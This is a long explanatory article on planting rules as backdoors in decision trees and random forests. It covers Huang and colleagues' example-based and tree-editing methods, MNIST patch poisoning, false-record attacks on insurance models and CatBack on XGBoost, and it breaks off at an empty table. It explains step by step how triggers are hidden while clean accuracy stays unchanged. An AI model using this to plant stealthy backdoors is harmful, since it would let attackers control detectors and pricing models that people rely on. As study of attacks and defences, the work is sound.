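# Rules embedded in machine-learning models as backdoors, and the defences against them

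## Decision trees, training data and backdoors

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as a species for a flower, a digit for an image, or "attack" or "normal" for a network connection. In machine learning, a training algorithm works out the tests the classifier uses to choose a label from labelled examples, rather than a person writing them by hand. Any pattern that links the examples to their labels, sensible or not, can end up in the model.

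People can also deliberately embed a rule in a model, such as "if these features have these values, give this label". They change the model so that it obeys the rule but works as before on other inputs. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2020) shows how to do this for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The rule can be helpful, for example when a doctor knows something about a disease that is missing from a small set of patient records. But attackers can also use embedded rules, because anyone who knows the rule can get the label they want by setting the right feature values. Huang and colleagues consider embedding a malicious rule equivalent to a backdoor attack.

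### How a tree classifies

The usual small example of training data is a table of irises that goes back to a 1936 article by the statistician Ronald Fisher. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page, it gives the length and width, in centimetres, of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. These four measurements are the features, and the species (setosa, versicolor or virginica) is the label.

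A decision tree sorts a flower by a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number, and the outcome decides which of two branches the flower takes next. The flower starts at the top node, the root, and stops at a leaf, which carries a label. Huang and colleagues trained an Iris tree with eight leaves, so there are eight ways through it:

| Tests from root to leaf | Label |
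|---|---|
| petal length ≤ 2.6 | setosa |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width ≤ 1.75, petal length ≤ 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.65 | versicolor |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width ≤ 1.75, petal length ≤ 4.95, petal width > 1.65 | virginica |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width ≤ 1.75, petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 | virginica |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width ≤ 1.75, petal length > 4.95, petal width > 1.55 | versicolor |
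| petal length > 2.6, petal width > 1.75, petal length > 4.85 | virginica |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width > 1.75, petal length ≤ 4.85, sepal width ≤ 3.1 | virginica |
| petal length > 2.6, petal width > 1.75, petal length ≤ 4.85, sepal width > 3.1 | versicolor |

A flower with petals 4.5 cm long and 1.3 cm wide reaches the versicolor leaf in the second row because its petal length is above 2.6 cm, its petal width is below 1.75 cm, its petal length is below 4.95 cm and its petal width is below 1.65 cm.

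Each row is a path, which can be read as an if-then rule. The premise is the path's tests joined by "and", and the conclusion is the leaf's label. A single tree is therefore a list of rules that a person can read, and every possible input (here, a flower) satisfies the premise of exactly one rule. This tree never tests sepal length, and it uses sepal width only for a few flowers with wide but fairly short petals.

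Training grows the tree from the root down. The algorithm starts with all the examples in one group, tries out splits (a feature and a threshold), and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, measure purity by entropy, though other measures such as Gini impurity do the same job. If a group contains the classes in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

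H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

which is zero when every example has the same label and largest when the classes are evenly mixed. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes. For the 150 irises the starting entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58. The test "petal length ≤ 2.6" puts the 50 setosas on one side, with entropy 0, and the 100 other flowers on the other, with entropy 1. The gain is 1.58 − (100/150) × 1, or about 0.92. The algorithm then treats each group in the same way. It stops when no split brings any gain or when the tree reaches a set depth, and it gives each leaf the commonest label among the examples there.

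The gain depends only on how many examples of each class fall on each side of a split, so a few changed labels can change how the whole tree is built. Calzavara and colleagues give an example of a split with a handful of points and a gain of 0.16. Changing the label of one point on the left cuts the gain to 0.05, while changing the label of a different point raises it to 0.44. In a large dataset, a single label will rarely alter the root split, which is computed from every example, but the groups get smaller lower in the tree, so each example has more influence there.

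### Forests and voting

A random forest makes up for this instability with numbers. It consists of many trees, and the algorithm trains each of them on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so that some examples turn up twice and others not at all. Each tree also gets only some of the features. To classify an input x, the forest runs it through every tree and takes the label with the most votes. If Tᵢ(x) is the answer of tree i, the forest's answer is

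M(x) = the label y for which the number of trees with Tᵢ(x) = y is largest.

A forest can be considerably more accurate than a single tree. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a single tree classified 88.1 per cent of test images of handwritten digits correctly, and a forest of 200 trees classified 94.3 per cent correctly. On a set of Microsoft malware data, one tree reached 64.8 per cent and a forest of 300 reached 71.0 per cent. On the Iris data, with only 112 training flowers, the forest was no more accurate than a single tree.

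An ensemble of trees is harder to read than a single tree. An input takes one path through each tree, and the combination of those paths is its joint path. A hundred trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. Many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but far too many remain to read by hand.

Gradient-boosted trees are the other common kind of ensemble. The algorithm trains the trees one after another, each to reduce the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known implementations.

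Tree ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data, meaning records in rows and features in columns, as in hospital files or credit applications. *TabTune* (2025) describes boosted trees as the de facto standard for such data in both research and production. Their position is less secure now that neural networks pretrained for tables, such as TabPFN, do well on small and medium-sized ones, but *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) still counts boosted trees as a strong and widely used baseline. General language models have not displaced them either. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers and found language-based methods competitive on tables mainly when there are only a few training examples.

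Backdoors in tree models also matter for security. Huang and colleagues call random forests the most important machine-learning method for intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network traffic. They base this on a 2018 survey, so the ranking may have changed, but researchers still study tree models in this role. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests both random forests and XGBoost on phishing and network-intrusion data. An intrusion detector is an obvious target for a planted rule, because an attacker who can make it label certain traffic "normal" can avoid detection.

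### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that sends out large amounts of spam containing a competitor's name. A spam filter trained on those messages associates the name with spam and sends the competitor's real mail to the junk folder.

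A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Cinà and colleagues describe an early case in which a traffic-sign classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the trigger, as a speed-limit sign. Backdoors matter most when the person who uses a model did not train it. A customer who pays an outside service to train a model will normally test it on data that the service never saw, but a model with a backdoor can pass this test because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

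Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but each can occur without the other. Random wrong labels poison a dataset without planting a backdoor, and someone can plant a backdoor by editing a finished model without touching the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, therefore lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning separately.

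The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Huang and colleagues show a set of these digits with a white patch of four pixels near the bottom right corner. The model with the backdoor classifies them all as 8s, whatever the digit. Without the patch, it gives the digits their usual labels.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Rule accuracy, which most papers on backdoors call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the planted label. A successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged and brings rule accuracy close to 100 per cent.

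Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured clean accuracy and rule accuracy for a random forest of 100 trees. They took 8,000 MNIST training images, stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into the corner of some of them, and relabelled those as 0. With 5 per cent of the training images altered, rule accuracy was 100 per cent and clean accuracy was 94.80 per cent, against 94.75 per cent for a forest trained on untouched data. Checking clean accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

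They also tried plain label flipping, giving randomly chosen images a random wrong label and leaving the pixels unchanged. With a fifth of the labels (1,600) wrong, the clean accuracy of a logistic regression model (a simpler, linear classifier) fell from 90.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the forest's fell by less than one point. Yet the forest learned the patch perfectly from a quarter as many altered images. This is probably because trees choose splits by information gain. Random errors do not line up with any feature, but splitting on a corner pixel that is white only when the label is 0 gives a high gain. *CatBack* (2025) examines backdoors of this kind in models for tabular data, including XGBoost.

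### The general form of a rule

The patch is a special case of something simpler. Huang and colleagues write every rule as a set of feature ranges that together imply a label:

(fᵢ ∈ [lᵢ, uᵢ] for every feature i in G) ⇒ y

Here G is the set of features in the rule's premise, lᵢ and uᵢ are the smallest and largest values allowed for feature i, and y is the label. The premise is a conjunction, so all its conditions must hold. Features outside G can have any value.

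For the MNIST patch the features are pixels. Let f(i, j) be the brightness of the pixel at coordinates (i, j), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let ε be a small number. The rule is then

f(24,25), f(24,26), f(25,25), f(25,26) ∈ [1 − ε, 1] ⇒ 8

The trigger is the premise of the rule, and the planted label is its conclusion. The rule fixes four of an image's 784 pixels, and the other 780 can take any value.

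The same form covers harmless rules, such as local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change its label. For a given input x and a small distance d, the rule's condition is that every feature is within d of its value in x, and its conclusion is the label the model already gives x. A model that satisfies this rule is harder to fool with inputs close to x.

Huang and colleagues use a small rule about irises as their running example, and it will serve here as well:

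(sepal width = 2.5) ∧ (petal width = 0.7) ⇒ versicolor

The symbol ∧ means "and", and an exact value is a range whose two ends are equal. Setting any flower's sepal width to 2.5 and its petal width to 0.7, while leaving the other two measurements unchanged, makes it a rule-satisfying input. Labelling that input versicolor and adding it to the training data makes it a rule-satisfying example.

The tree in the table above obeys this rule only for some petal lengths. A petal width of 0.7 passes the tests "≤ 1.75", "≤ 1.65" and "≤ 1.55", and the remaining paths don't test sepal width, so the prediction depends only on petal length. The tree predicts setosa up to 2.6 cm, versicolor from there to 4.95 cm, as the rule requires, and virginica above 4.95 cm. Embedding the rule requires changing the setosa and virginica predictions to versicolor without making the tree less accurate on real flowers.

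Rule accuracy does not start from zero, because a model with no embedded rule still gives the rule's label to some of the inputs that satisfy it. Huang and colleagues measured this baseline by testing forests with no embedded rules on 20 random rules for each dataset. The forests gave the rule's label to 36.4 per cent of rule-satisfying inputs on Iris, which has three labels, and to 56.2 per cent on the malware data, which has two. A rule accuracy of 60 per cent would therefore be far above the baseline on MNIST, where the same test gave 9.6 per cent, but would mean little on the malware data. Khan and Abusaqer reduce the baseline by leaving out images that truly belong to the target class.

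Three questions remain open. Is embedding a rule an attack, and if only sometimes, what makes it one? What hides the behaviour, besides the fact that accuracy on clean data hardly changes? Which defences work: anomaly detection, which flags inputs that the model handles differently from ordinary ones; pruning, which removes branches that contribute little on trusted data; or extracting the rule from the model?

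## How a rule is put into a tree ensemble

Embedding the Iris rule means making the tree classify every flower with a sepal width of 2.5 and a petal width of 0.7 as versicolor, while real flowers keep the labels they had. Huang and colleagues define measurable criteria for these two aims and give two algorithms for meeting them. The example-based method adds examples that satisfy the rule to the training data and retrains. The tree-editing method leaves the data unchanged and inserts new tests into trained trees.

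### Preservation and verifiability

Preservation means that clean accuracy barely changes. If M is the original model, M′ the model with the rule and D a set of ordinary test inputs, the criterion is

accuracy(M, D) − accuracy(M′, D) ≤ α

where α is the largest loss that the person embedding the rule will accept. Huang and colleagues fix no value for α and simply report the accuracies, so preservation is a matter of degree.

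Verifiability requires a rule accuracy of exactly 1.0, which means the model must give the rule's label to every test input after that input has been changed as little as possible to satisfy the rule. A feature already in the rule's range keeps its value, and a feature outside the range moves to the nearest end. If a rule allowed sepal widths from 2.4 to 2.6, a flower with a sepal width of 3.1 would get 2.6, and a flower with 2.5 would stay as it was.

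Both criteria apply to any embedded rule, helpful or harmful. For a malicious rule, Huang and colleagues add a third, stealthiness, meaning that the embedding must be hard to detect.

The choice of rule limits how well a model can meet both criteria at once. Any model that follows a rule must misclassify the real inputs that satisfy the premise but belong to another class. A rule that made every flower with a petal width of 1.3 a setosa would lower accuracy, because many versicolors have petals of that width. The rule in the running example causes no such errors on the Iris table, because no flower in it has a petal width of 0.7.

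### Which paths have to change

Both algorithms start by comparing each path through the tree with the rule. Three cases are possible, and the Iris tree has examples of all of them.

- **No shared feature.** The path "petal length ≤ 2.6", which ends in setosa, tests neither sepal width nor petal width. A rule-satisfying flower can take it, because the rule allows any petal length.
- **Consistent with the rule.** Two paths test petal width but accept the value 0.7. One covers petal lengths above 2.6 and up to 4.95 and ends in versicolor. The other covers petal lengths above 4.95 and ends in virginica.
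- **Inconsistent with the rule.** The other five paths all require a petal width above 1.55, 1.65 or 1.75. No flower with a petal width of 0.7 can take them, so they can stay as they are.

An input that satisfies the rule therefore always takes a path that is consistent with the rule or shares no feature with it. If all these paths end in the rule's label, rule accuracy is 1.0. Huang and colleagues call any of these paths that end in a different label "unlearned". The Iris tree has two unlearned paths, the setosa path and the virginica path with petal width ≤ 1.55.

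Removing every unlearned path achieves more than verifiability requires. The tree then gives the rule's label to every possible input that satisfies the rule, not only to those in the test set used to measure rule accuracy.

The algorithms have to split each unlearned path so that rule-satisfying inputs end at a leaf with the rule's label and most real inputs end where they did before. Simply relabelling the existing leaves would also embed the rule, but the setosa path carries real setosas as well as rule-satisfying flowers, so changing its label to versicolor would misclassify every setosa.

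### Adding examples and retraining

The example-based method works in rounds:

1. Train a tree and list its unlearned paths.
2. For each unlearned path, pick at random one training example that follows it.
3. Make a copy of that example, set the copy's features to the rule's values and give it the rule's label.
4. Add the copies to the training data, train a new tree and list its unlearned paths.
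5. Repeat from step 2 until no unlearned path is left or the number of rounds reaches a set maximum.

A new example made from one on the unlearned path lands where the tree needs to change. If the rule specifies exact values, setting the rule's features to those values keeps the example on the path, because the path either doesn't test those features or allows the new values. The changed example reaches the same leaf as before, but with a different label. The leaf is now impure, and the training algorithm can reduce the impurity by splitting it.

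Huang and colleagues call this a "black-box" method because the user cannot alter the training algorithm. But the method needs more access than that term implies, since the user has to read the trained tree to find the unlearned paths, and has to be able to add data and retrain several times.

In the first round on Iris, the algorithm adds two examples. One might be a setosa with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, whose sepal width becomes 2.5, whose petal width becomes 0.7 and whose label becomes versicolor. The other might be a virginica with petals 5.0 cm long and 1.5 cm wide, changed in the same way. The retrained tree that Huang and colleagues print has nine leaves instead of eight. Sorted by petal width, its predictions are as follows:

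| Petal width (cm) | Label |
|---|---|
| up to 0.65 | setosa |
| above 0.65, up to 1.05 | versicolor |
| above 1.05, up to 1.55 | versicolor if petal length ≤ 4.95, otherwise virginica |
| above 1.55, up to 1.65 | versicolor |
| above 1.65, up to 1.75 | virginica if petal length ≤ 4.95, otherwise versicolor |
| above 1.75 | versicolor if petal length ≤ 4.85 and sepal width > 3.1, otherwise virginica |

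The root of the original tree tested whether petal length was at most 2.6, while the new root tests whether petal width is at most 0.65. The old test no longer separates setosas from everything else, because the data now contain a short-petalled flower labelled versicolor, but petal width still does. The widest setosa petals in the Iris table measure 0.6 cm and the added examples have 0.7, so a threshold halfway between them leaves all the setosas on one side. The threshold of 1.05 was probably chosen the same way, as it is halfway between 0.7 and 1.4, the smallest petal width of any virginica.

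The new tree obeys the rule, since a flower with a petal width of 0.7 is always a versicolor. But it reaches that answer without testing sepal width, which it uses only for flowers with petals wider than 1.75 cm. It obeys a broader rule than the one that the examples were meant to teach:

(petal width > 0.65) ∧ (petal width ≤ 1.05) ⇒ versicolor

Someone who did not know about the sepal condition could get the label versicolor by setting petal width to 0.9 and changing nothing else.

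This happens because one of the rule's two features is enough to separate the labels. Once a test on petal width has isolated the added examples, a test on sepal width would give no further information gain. The same could happen with a white patch on MNIST images. Pixels near the corner are almost always black in ordinary digits, so a tree may need to test only one pixel of the patch.

Neither clean accuracy nor rule accuracy would reveal the difference. Clean accuracy does not fall, because no real iris has a petal width between 0.6 and 1.0, and rule accuracy is measured only on inputs that satisfy the whole rule. Finding the difference would require testing inputs that meet only some of the rule's conditions.

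### Inserting tests into finished trees

The tree-editing method needs no retraining. For each unlearned path it chooses a node v on the path and one feature f from the rule. If the rule requires f to have the value b, the algorithm puts two tests and a new leaf in front of v:

- If f ≤ b − ε, continue to v as before.
- Otherwise, if f ≤ b + ε, stop at the new leaf, which has the rule's label.
- Otherwise, continue to v as before.

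Here ε is a small number. Inputs whose value of f lies in the narrow band around b now get the rule's label, and all others reach v and get the label they had before. The two routes to v are inconsistent with the rule, so no input that satisfies the rule can take them. The method can also use a wider band, which matters when the rule covers a range of values, as in the robustness rules described earlier.

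The Iris tree needs two such insertions, one at the setosa leaf and one at the virginica leaf. The algorithm picks the feature for each at random. If it picks petal width for the setosa leaf, the tree still classifies flowers with petals up to 2.6 cm long as setosa, unless their petal width is within ε of 0.7, when it classifies them as versicolor. If it picks sepal width for the virginica leaf, the tree classifies flowers on that path as versicolor when their sepal width is within ε of 2.5.

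Because each insertion tests a single feature, the edited tree also gives the rule's label to some flowers that don't meet all of the rule's conditions. For example, it classifies a flower with short petals and a petal width of 0.7 cm as versicolor, whatever its sepal width. The band of petal widths where this happens is only 2ε wide, much narrower than the 0.4 cm band in the retrained tree.

A single insertion at the root would also embed the rule, but Huang and colleagues avoid this because it would change tests on paths that are inconsistent with the rule and don't need changing. It could also create branches that no input can reach. For example, if the root sent flowers with a petal width below 0.7 down one branch, a later test on that branch for a petal width above 1.75 could never succeed.

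The algorithm instead starts at the leaf of an unlearned path and moves up towards the root. It stops when it reaches a node that also lies on a path that needs no change, or a node whose subtree already tests all of the rule's features. It then randomly picks one of the nodes it has passed. An insertion higher up the tree can correct several unlearned paths at once, and Huang and colleagues expect it to survive pruning better than one at a leaf.

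After each insertion, the algorithm removes the paths it has corrected from its list. No path gets more than one insertion, so a single rule makes the tree at most two levels deeper. The procedure guarantees verifiability for each tree because it stops only after correcting every unlearned path. The example-based method has no such guarantee, because each round of retraining can rearrange the whole tree and create new unlearned paths.

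### From one tree to a forest

In a forest, the rule does not have to be in every tree. If the forest has n trees, then

q = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1

of them form a majority, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n rounded down. If q trees give the rule's label to every rule-satisfying input, the forest does too, however the others vote. A forest of 100 trees needs 51 changed trees, and a forest of 300 needs 151.

Each changed tree can also carry only part of the rule, such as the condition on a single feature. An input that satisfies the whole rule satisfies every part of it, so all the changed trees still vote for the rule's label. An input that satisfies only one condition usually does not get enough votes for that label. Suppose that 51 of 100 trees carry the Iris rule, 26 with the condition on petal width and 25 with the condition on sepal width. A setosa with a petal width of 0.7 and a sepal width of 3.4 satisfies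 only the petal-width condition, so it gets 26 planted votes for versicolor, and the other 74 trees vote as they would have without the rule.

The same mechanism helps preservation. A single tree mislabels a real input that falls into an inserted band or a split that retraining has moved, but a forest does so only if this happens in enough trees to change the vote. Huang and colleagues do not prove that preservation holds, but they tested the effect on 500 single trees and 500 forests for each dataset, with different rules and random choices of training data. The change in clean accuracy varied much less among the forests than among the single trees.

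In the example-based method, Huang and colleagues add their examples directly to the samples of the trees they have selected, after the forest has drawn those samples at random. An attacker who can only add examples to the common dataset cannot do this. Each tree would get a different part of the added data, because a sample of the usual size, drawn with replacement, contains any given example with a probability of about 63 per cent. Adding examples to the common dataset can still succeed, as it did in Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment, but it is a different attack, and Huang and colleagues' results do not show how well it works.

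Editing a majority of the trees is enough only if the ensemble decides by majority vote. An ensemble of regression trees averages their predictions, so Huang and colleagues conclude that every tree has to change. In gradient boosting, the label depends on the sum of the trees' scores, so a bare majority of edited trees may not outweigh the rest. Huang and colleagues present both methods as applicable to XGBoost, but they tested them only on single trees and random forests.

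### Results with a single rule

They ran the methods on six datasets: Iris, MNIST, the Microsoft malware data, Breast Cancer (tumour measurements), Cod-RNA (properties of RNA sequences) and Sensorless (signals from electric motors, with 11 classes). For each dataset they generated 20 random rules by choosing some features, drawing a value for each from its range in the training data and choosing a label at random. All results are averages over the 20 rules.

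Both methods reached a rule accuracy of 100 per cent on all six datasets. Before embedding, the single trees had given the rule's label to between 9.3 per cent (MNIST) and 58.2 per cent (Cod-RNA) of rule-satisfying inputs. Clean accuracy, shown here in per cent for single trees, changed little:

| Dataset | Training examples | Examples added | Original tree | Example-based | Tree-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
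| Iris | 112 | 3.3 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| Breast Cancer | 398 | 13.3 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Cod-RNA | 59,535 | 529 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,393 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Sensorless | 48,509 | 466 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Malware | 49,000 | 1,519 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.8 |

The largest average loss in clean accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, on Iris. The Iris test set has only 38 flowers, so each extra mistake lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, and the average loss equals about a third of one extra mistake. On the malware data, retraining happened to raise clean accuracy by half a point.

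The added examples make up between 0.9 per cent (Cod-RNA) and 5.7 per cent (MNIST) of the original training set, with Iris at 2.9 per cent. Their number depends mostly on how many unlearned paths the tree has, because the method needed between 1.01 and 1.68 examples per path. The MNIST tree had 3,130 unlearned paths on average and the Sensorless tree 424, so MNIST took seven times as many examples as Sensorless, although their training sets are similar in size. These are the numbers needed to correct every path, and an attacker who would accept a rule accuracy of 95 per cent might need fewer.

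Tree editing took few insertions, on average 3.6 for the 3,130 unlearned paths in an MNIST tree and 3.3 for the 409 in a Cod-RNA tree. These counts are hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which forbids an insertion above any path that needs no change. In a tree with two classes, the last split before a leaf usually separates one label from the other, so most unlearned leaves should have a neighbour that already carries the rule's label. The algorithm would then have to insert tests at hundreds of separate leaves. Perhaps the program that produced the results inserts tests higher in the tree than the published procedure allows. It would still embed the rule, but the published argument that side effects are limited would not fully apply.

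In forests, the effect on clean accuracy almost disappeared. The times are for one rule on an ordinary PC with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Dataset | Trees | Original clean accuracy (%) | Example-based (%) | Tree-editing (%) | Example-based, seconds | Tree-editing, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 1.522 | 0.558 |
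| Cod-RNA | 100 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 382.8 | 49.18 |
| MNIST | 200 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 15,261 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 1,001 | 173 |
| Malware | 300 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 1,289 | 489 |

Tree editing was faster than the example-based method every time. On MNIST it took about half an hour, while the example-based method took over four hours because it has to retrain each selected tree at least once. Huang and colleagues state that both algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

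It is fairly easy to preserve accuracy on clean inputs when the embedded rule is random. A combination of values drawn independently for each feature will often resemble no real input, so a model can follow the rule without getting many real inputs wrong. An attacker can choose such a combination on purpose. A doctor who wants to add medical knowledge has less freedom, because a useful rule has to apply to real patients, so its effect on clean accuracy depends on whether it is correct.

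### The EKiML tool

Huang and colleagues published their program as EKiML. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes it as part of a collection of testing tools from several British universities, with support from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The user writes a rule into a source file and chooses a dataset, a model type (single tree or forest) and one of the two embedding methods. The program can also prune the model or search a finished model for an embedded rule.

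Their worked example uses a dataset that is not among the six above. It contains recordings from 30 people who wore a smartphone at the waist while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. Each recording has 561 features, and the classifier has to name the activity. The rule fixes three of the features:

(feature 2 = −0.11) ∧ (feature 13 = 0.67) ∧ (feature 442 = −0.999) ⇒ class 5

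The example-based method embedded this rule in a single tree in about 44 seconds. It added 184 examples to a training set of 7,209 (2.6 per cent) and reached a rule accuracy of 100 per cent. Berthier and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minor. A run with one rule and one tree adds little statistical evidence, but the loss is in the same range as in the larger experiments.

### Several rules at once

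The two methods differ more clearly when a forest has to obey several rules. Huang and colleagues tested this on the Sensorless and malware data with up to nine random rules. Tree editing kept rule accuracy at 1.000 throughout. The example-based method did not:

| Number of rules | Rule accuracy, Sensorless | Examples added, Sensorless | Rule accuracy, malware | Examples added, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
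| 1 | 1.000 | 497 | 1.000 | 1,622 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 1,408 | 1.000 | 5,593 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 2,344 | 1.000 | 10,050 |
| 7 | 0.921 | 3,435 | 0.999 | 14,965 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 4,783 | 0.998 | 19,875 |

Without a guarantee, rule accuracy can fall, as it did on Sensorless, to 0.889. Every round of retraining has to satisfy all nine rules at once, and a split that helps with one rule can undo another. Rule accuracy hardly fell on the malware data, but Sensorless is the harder test because its baseline is 9.2 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent for the malware data.

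The amount of added data also grows quickly. With nine rules, the examples added for each tree equalled 10 per cent of the original training set on Sensorless and 41 per cent on the malware data. Clean accuracy still fell by only 0.12 percentage points on Sensorless and 0.58 on the malware data. Tree editing, with fewer than 30 insertions per tree, reduced it by 0.002 points on Sensorless and did not change it on the malware data.

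Tree editing loses most of its speed advantage as rules are added, however. On Sensorless, it was almost six times as fast as the example-based method for one rule, but for nine rules it took 16,583 seconds, compared with the other method's 21,024. Each rule can also add two levels to a tree, so a tree limited to 20 levels in training could have 38 after nine rules. Retrained trees stay within the original limit. Huang and colleagues designed their methods for one concise rule at a time, and they expect a model with many malicious rules to be easier to detect.

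## The view that embedding a malicious rule is a backdoor attack

Each embedding algorithm follows the same steps whether a rule adds a doctor's knowledge or lets an attacker past an intrusion detector. Huang and colleagues therefore call embedding malicious knowledge equivalent to a backdoor attack, and extracting it equivalent to the defence. Their claim covers only rules that give someone unauthorised control over a model.

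### The argument for equivalence

The argument starts from Huang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor attack, in which the adversary who plants the trigger may be the person who trains the model or anyone able to modify it. One of their examples is a training service that returns a customer's model with an extra rule in it. They also cite work by Bachl and others on backdoors in random forests for intrusion detection.

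As with the white patch, the trigger is the premise of a rule and the planted label is its conclusion, so adding the trigger to an input is the same as making the input satisfy the premise. Anyone who embeds the patch rule in a digit classifier has therefore planted a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues extend this to other triggers from image research, including glasses in photographs of faces, and say that the general form of a rule can express them all. Glasses are harder to express this way than a patch because they cover different pixels when the head moves, so no fixed set of pixel ranges picks out every photograph of someone wearing them. The form suits tables better because a column always holds the same feature.

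An experiment with helpful rules supports the claim that the same algorithms can embed both helpful and malicious rules. Huang and colleagues embedded the local robustness rule, which requires that small changes to an example not change its label, for 200 training examples from each dataset. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of each example and measured how often the forest still gave the right label. On the malware data, the rate rose from 72.5 to 100 per cent with either method. On MNIST, it rose from 93.7 to 99.7 per cent with the example-based method and to 100 per cent with tree editing.

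Tree editing also lowered clean accuracy on the malware data from 71.0 to 69.4 per cent. None of the forests lost that much when Huang and colleagues embedded a single random rule, so one cannot distinguish an attack from an improvement by a drop in clean accuracy.

Stealthiness is the only success criterion reserved for malicious rules. A doctor who embeds a rule doesn't need it to be stealthy, but it may be anyway, because neither algorithm has a separate step for making rules stealthy.

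The tutorial on the EKiML tool also uses the language of backdoor attacks. It was written by Berthier and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the embedding methods. They use "trigger" as a synonym for the embedded knowledge and call the classifier with the rule "attacked", although the rule in their example only links three motion-sensor readings to an activity.

### False records in insurance models

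If the view is right, someone who can only add examples to a table of training data should sometimes be able to plant a rule. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested this on two insurance datasets in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. For each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model and a neural network, then added false records to the training data and retrained. They cite Huang and colleagues' work as evidence that backdoors work against several kinds of algorithm.

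The health-insurance models predict how much a person will claim. The amounts in the data run from 1,122 to 63,770, and the training set has 11,123 records. Kühlem and colleagues made up three people who would normally have high predicted claims and gave each a claim of only 12,645. For each person they chose a few features as the pattern to plant, such as having heart disease, living in York and working as an accountant. A model that learned this pattern would predict low claims, and so justify low premiums, for accountants in York with heart disease.

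Adding a single false record halved the prediction for that record. To check that the models had learned the pattern and not just the record, the researchers made 20 test records that shared the pattern but differed in most other features. The median prediction for these also dropped after a few additions, though less steeply. Results were similar for all three patterns and for a second series of attacks in which the added records varied outside the pattern. The runs stopped at 30 added records, or 0.3 per cent of the training set, and the error on ordinary test records did not change noticeably.

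The attack worked poorly on the vehicle-insurance models, which label claims as fraudulent or legitimate and were trained on 12,335 records. In most cases Kühlem and colleagues had to add at least 200 identical copies of a false record before the models labelled even that record legitimate. The most successful pattern included a Mercedes, a make with only three examples in the training set. The neural network labelled the copied record legitimate after 40 additions, but it needed more than 200 to do the same for other records with the pattern, and the boosted trees needed even more. When the added records varied outside the pattern, the attack failed on the boosted trees. On the neural network it was unreliable even after 1,000 additions, about 8 per cent of the training set.

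Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference:

- **Features.** The health data have fewer features, and some of the influential ones have rare values that suit a planted pattern. The fraud data have more features, so a pattern may need more of them to succeed.
- **Bias towards fraud.** The researchers tuned the fraud models to miss as little fraud as possible. The models catch 95.7 per cent of fraudulent claims, but only about 12 per cent of the claims they flag are fraudulent. Moving such a model towards "legitimate" probably takes more false records.
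- **Complexity.** The neural network for fraud has 701 adjustable parameters, and the one for health claims has 52,291. Shrinking the health network did not protect it, but a much more complex version of the boosted fraud model was far easier to attack.

The published settings suggest a more specific cause for the boosted trees. Every leaf in the fraud model had to contain at least 170 training examples, compared with 27 in the health model, so a pattern with only a few dozen examples could not get its own leaf in the fraud model. The version that was easy to attack had a minimum of 20 examples per leaf.

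The two results also use different measures of success, which were a large fall in the predicted amount for health claims and a change of label for fraud. Kühlem and colleagues report no rule accuracy for either. When Huang and colleagues extend their rules to models that predict numbers, they require the prediction to stay within a small interval whenever the premise holds. Halving a predicted claim shows that a few records can have a strong influence, but it does not meet that standard.

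### Altered records in XGBoost models

*CatBack* reports high attack success rates. The attacker alters some existing training rows and gives them the target label, instead of adding new rows. In the XGBoost tests, the attacker has no control over training. The table shows the results with 1 per cent of the training rows altered and the rarest label in each dataset as the target. All figures are percentages.

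| Dataset | Rows with the target label | Clean accuracy, untouched data | Clean accuracy, altered data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
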